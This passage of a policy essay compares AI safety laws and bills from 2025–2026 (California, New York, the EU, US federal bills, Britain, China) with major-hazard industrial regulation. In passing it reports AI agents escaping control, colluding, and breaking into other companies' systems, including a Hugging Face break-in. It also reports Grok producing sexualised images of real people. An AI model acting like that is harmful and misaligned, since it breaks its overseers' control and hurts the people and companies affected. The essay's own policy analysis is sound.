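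SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its published safety framework, but the company writes the framework. If it sets itself a low standard and meets it, the state has little basis for acting against it. Incident reports go to California's emergency services office, which cannot order anyone to stop.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amendments removed the ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The amended law kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and created a small oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

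Both states passed laws without a disaster, but only after dropping the part that would have let anyone block a developer. Britain's regulators gained that power over oil platforms after 167 people died on Piper Alpha, so the governors' caution looks fairly typical.

### A postponement and a ban in the same European amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act. One change delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets welfare benefits. These duties were due in August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed, and industry had lobbied hard for more time.

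The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

A scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led to the ban. In the last days of 2025, users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Commission opened an investigation in January. Its original proposal for the amendment, published in November 2025, had not included the ban.

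The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal. The high-risk duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the first draft, even if nobody postpones them again. The difference is weaker evidence than it seems that visible harm speeds up lawmaking, because a ban needs no technical standards and legislators could attach this one to an amendment that was already on its way.

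A fairer comparison for the nudification ban is with the bans in the original AI Act, such as the one on scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Those bans took effect in February 2025, nearly four years after the first draft and well before the high-risk duties were due, so bans do move faster than duties. But the nudification ban was still about four times as fast, and the scandal probably explains much of the difference.

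However, visible harm did not keep the high-risk duties on schedule. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of software that scored them for risk. Systems that decide on welfare benefits are on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the duties for them have still been delayed. By the time of the delay, the Dutch scandal was five years old, and the remedy was a set of procedures that companies had to pay for. Grok's images, by contrast, were recent, nobody wanted to defend them in public, and legislators could ban them in a few lines.

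An AI accident that killed people would probably have the same effect on a simple prohibition. It might do much less to advance safety cases, which take years to organise and have no obvious connection to a single news story.

### Approval without a licensing law

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a change in American policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed such risks and tried to override state laws. In June, the administration's export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models, and an executive order introduced government evaluations of new models before release.

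The evaluations are officially voluntary, but they seem to have become almost an approval process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that has seen the government shut off a competitor's models has good reason to wait for permission.

This practice gives the federal government more practical power than California has, but it isn't a major-hazard regime. No statute specifies what evidence officials should demand from companies or what would satisfy them, and a new president could abandon it at once.

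On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same month, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord that set out four commitments but no dates. Microsoft and Amazon are not listed as signatories.

The deadlines were set in December, after the companies met the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

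A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, give it nothing to examine until summer, and still keep its promise. The accord may prove useful later if the six companies produce good audit methods, because a future law could make those methods compulsory, as American regulators did with the oil industry's own safety programme after Macondo.

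### Who could stop a model under the three bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because of that override. Its duties for frontier developers closely followed those in California's and New York's laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows.

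Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill on 23 July, with Trahan among five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in only two days earlier, so the incident cannot explain most of the bill. But it did lead to demands for changes, and by August Suhas Subramanyam, another supporter of the draft, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

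The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, leaves most of the checking to private "independent verification organisations". The government would license them, and the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to staff, records and systems. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. The first report could therefore arrive two years after the bill became law.

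The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the text defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A model with $2 trillion of expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected loss is $1 trillion. Under British safety law, the test is whether the company could reasonably have done more. A developer that could cut the risk to 0.1 percent for $1 billion would have to do so under the British test but not under the American one.

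The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A British inspector, by contrast, can stop work that endangers a single person. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not have justified an American suspension order. The developer would probably have had to report it, though, because the House text counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

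A first order would also expire after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding based on the latest facts. If officials did nothing, the model would become available again, whereas a British oil platform without an accepted safety case stays shut.

Another clause would make these orders the only way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The president could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as the administration may have done in June. Developers would gain a hearing, a written explanation and a right to go to court, which they lack when officials act without a set procedure. The effect on public safety would depend on how willing the commerce secretary was to act.

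A simpler flaw in the July text is that the regulator could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a tenth of that in just over two years, and its developer will fall outside the law. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

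Two newer proposals go further. Targeted News Service reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

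| | Who may block a model | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | The government, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers |
| MONITOR | The regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE | The commerce secretary, who can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

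MONITOR has the best default, because a model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it. But a release licence does not guard against accidents during testing. SAFE covers more of a model's life, since the government would test the model before the company used it internally. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research done by AI, which no other bill does.

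SAFE's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about fivefold in those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait, though it is not long by the standards of older industries. Victoria gave existing plants two years after Longford. Letting the secretary halt models in the meantime is sensible, provided that someone in the department knows enough to use that power.

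SAFE is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one of its sponsors is a Republican. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. It would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block certain models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests.

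AI developers have also drafted legislation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked Anthropic proposal as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Hashim also feared that passing a weak bill would use up the opportunity to pass a stronger one. Acting early with whatever text can pass carries that risk, although FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR all became stronger on state laws after the first draft failed to win enough support.

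### Britain and China

In July 2024 the British government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but has not published a bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would commit governments to human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents, and Britain would promote it while leading the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law.

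The history of chemical regulation is evidence against waiting for an international agreement before passing a domestic law. Waiting for a European directive may have delayed Britain's safety cases by several years, and an agreement among twenty governments, including the United States and China, could take much longer. Britain could also negotiate better if it had a domestic law to offer as a model, as it did in the talks on that directive.

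Under 2023 rules, China requires companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before launch. The rules are binding and officials can refuse approval, but they deal mostly with political content and other harmful output, not loss of control. The government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. In November 2026, its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

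China has gone further than the others in emergency planning. Its revised national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside hazards such as earthquakes and epidemics. The plan directs officials to prepare but does not require developers to prove anything.

### Where these rules fall among the four timings

| Rule | Date | Binding? | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
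| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force August 2025, enforceable August 2026 | Yes | Mainly the success of ChatGPT |
| SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Yes | The veto of a stricter bill |
| RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | From that date | Fear of future catastrophes |
| US restriction on Anthropic models | June 2026 | Yes | Probably alarm about cyberattacks |
| White House accord | September 2026, dates added in December | No | Followed a summer of AI incidents |
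| EU nudification ban | In force July 2026, applied December 2026 | Yes | The Grok scandal |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Not passed | Begun before the Hugging Face break-in |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, December 2026 | Not introduced | The incidents of 2026 and experts' warnings |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 2026 | Not passed | Loss of control over agents, and warnings from the industry |

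The EU's duties for general-purpose models are anticipatory, since no AI accident has yet become a defining disaster. The regulator can demand evidence and take a model off the market. The regime is incomplete, with a gap around testing and no emergency plan for the public, but Britain's 1978 gene-splicing rules were even less complete. California's law also came before any disaster, but it isn't a major-hazard regime because it includes no power to stop a model. The nudification ban followed domestic harm, but major-hazard law doesn't cover that kind of harm.

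Congress has not yet passed any of the American bills. If it passes one before a disaster, that law will be anticipatory. If it passes one only after a disaster, the law will resemble the offshore rules, which were drafted before a disaster and enacted after it. The incidents of 2026 have clearly influenced the bills. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cites developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", but also years of warnings from experts. Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, according to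 the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

This record offers plenty of support for the view that binding rules need a disaster. The White House accord is voluntary, SAFE would come late, and Britain's bill has not appeared. Two governors removed the strictest duty from their states' laws, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect. On this view, legislators will promise safety as long as the burden falls on someone in the future, and will postpone the date when it gets close.

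The objection fits America and Britain better than the EU. European legislators reopened the AI Act in 2026, under heavy pressure to make it easier on business, but kept the start date for enforcing the frontier duties. The Commission got its powers on time and was investigating OpenAI within three months. Perhaps the frontier duties survived because they affect a handful of companies, while the high-risk duties affect thousands.

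Delay is also weak evidence that a rule was not prompted by a disaster, since Britain took fifteen years after Flixborough to get full safety cases from its existing chemical plants. The last of the AI Act's high-risk duties are now due a little over seven years after the first draft. Compared with the rules that followed Piper Alpha and Longford, the early AI laws mostly lack a regulator that must approve an activity before it begins. The MONITOR bill would create one for the release of advanced models, and Congress has less than a month to vote on it before it expires.
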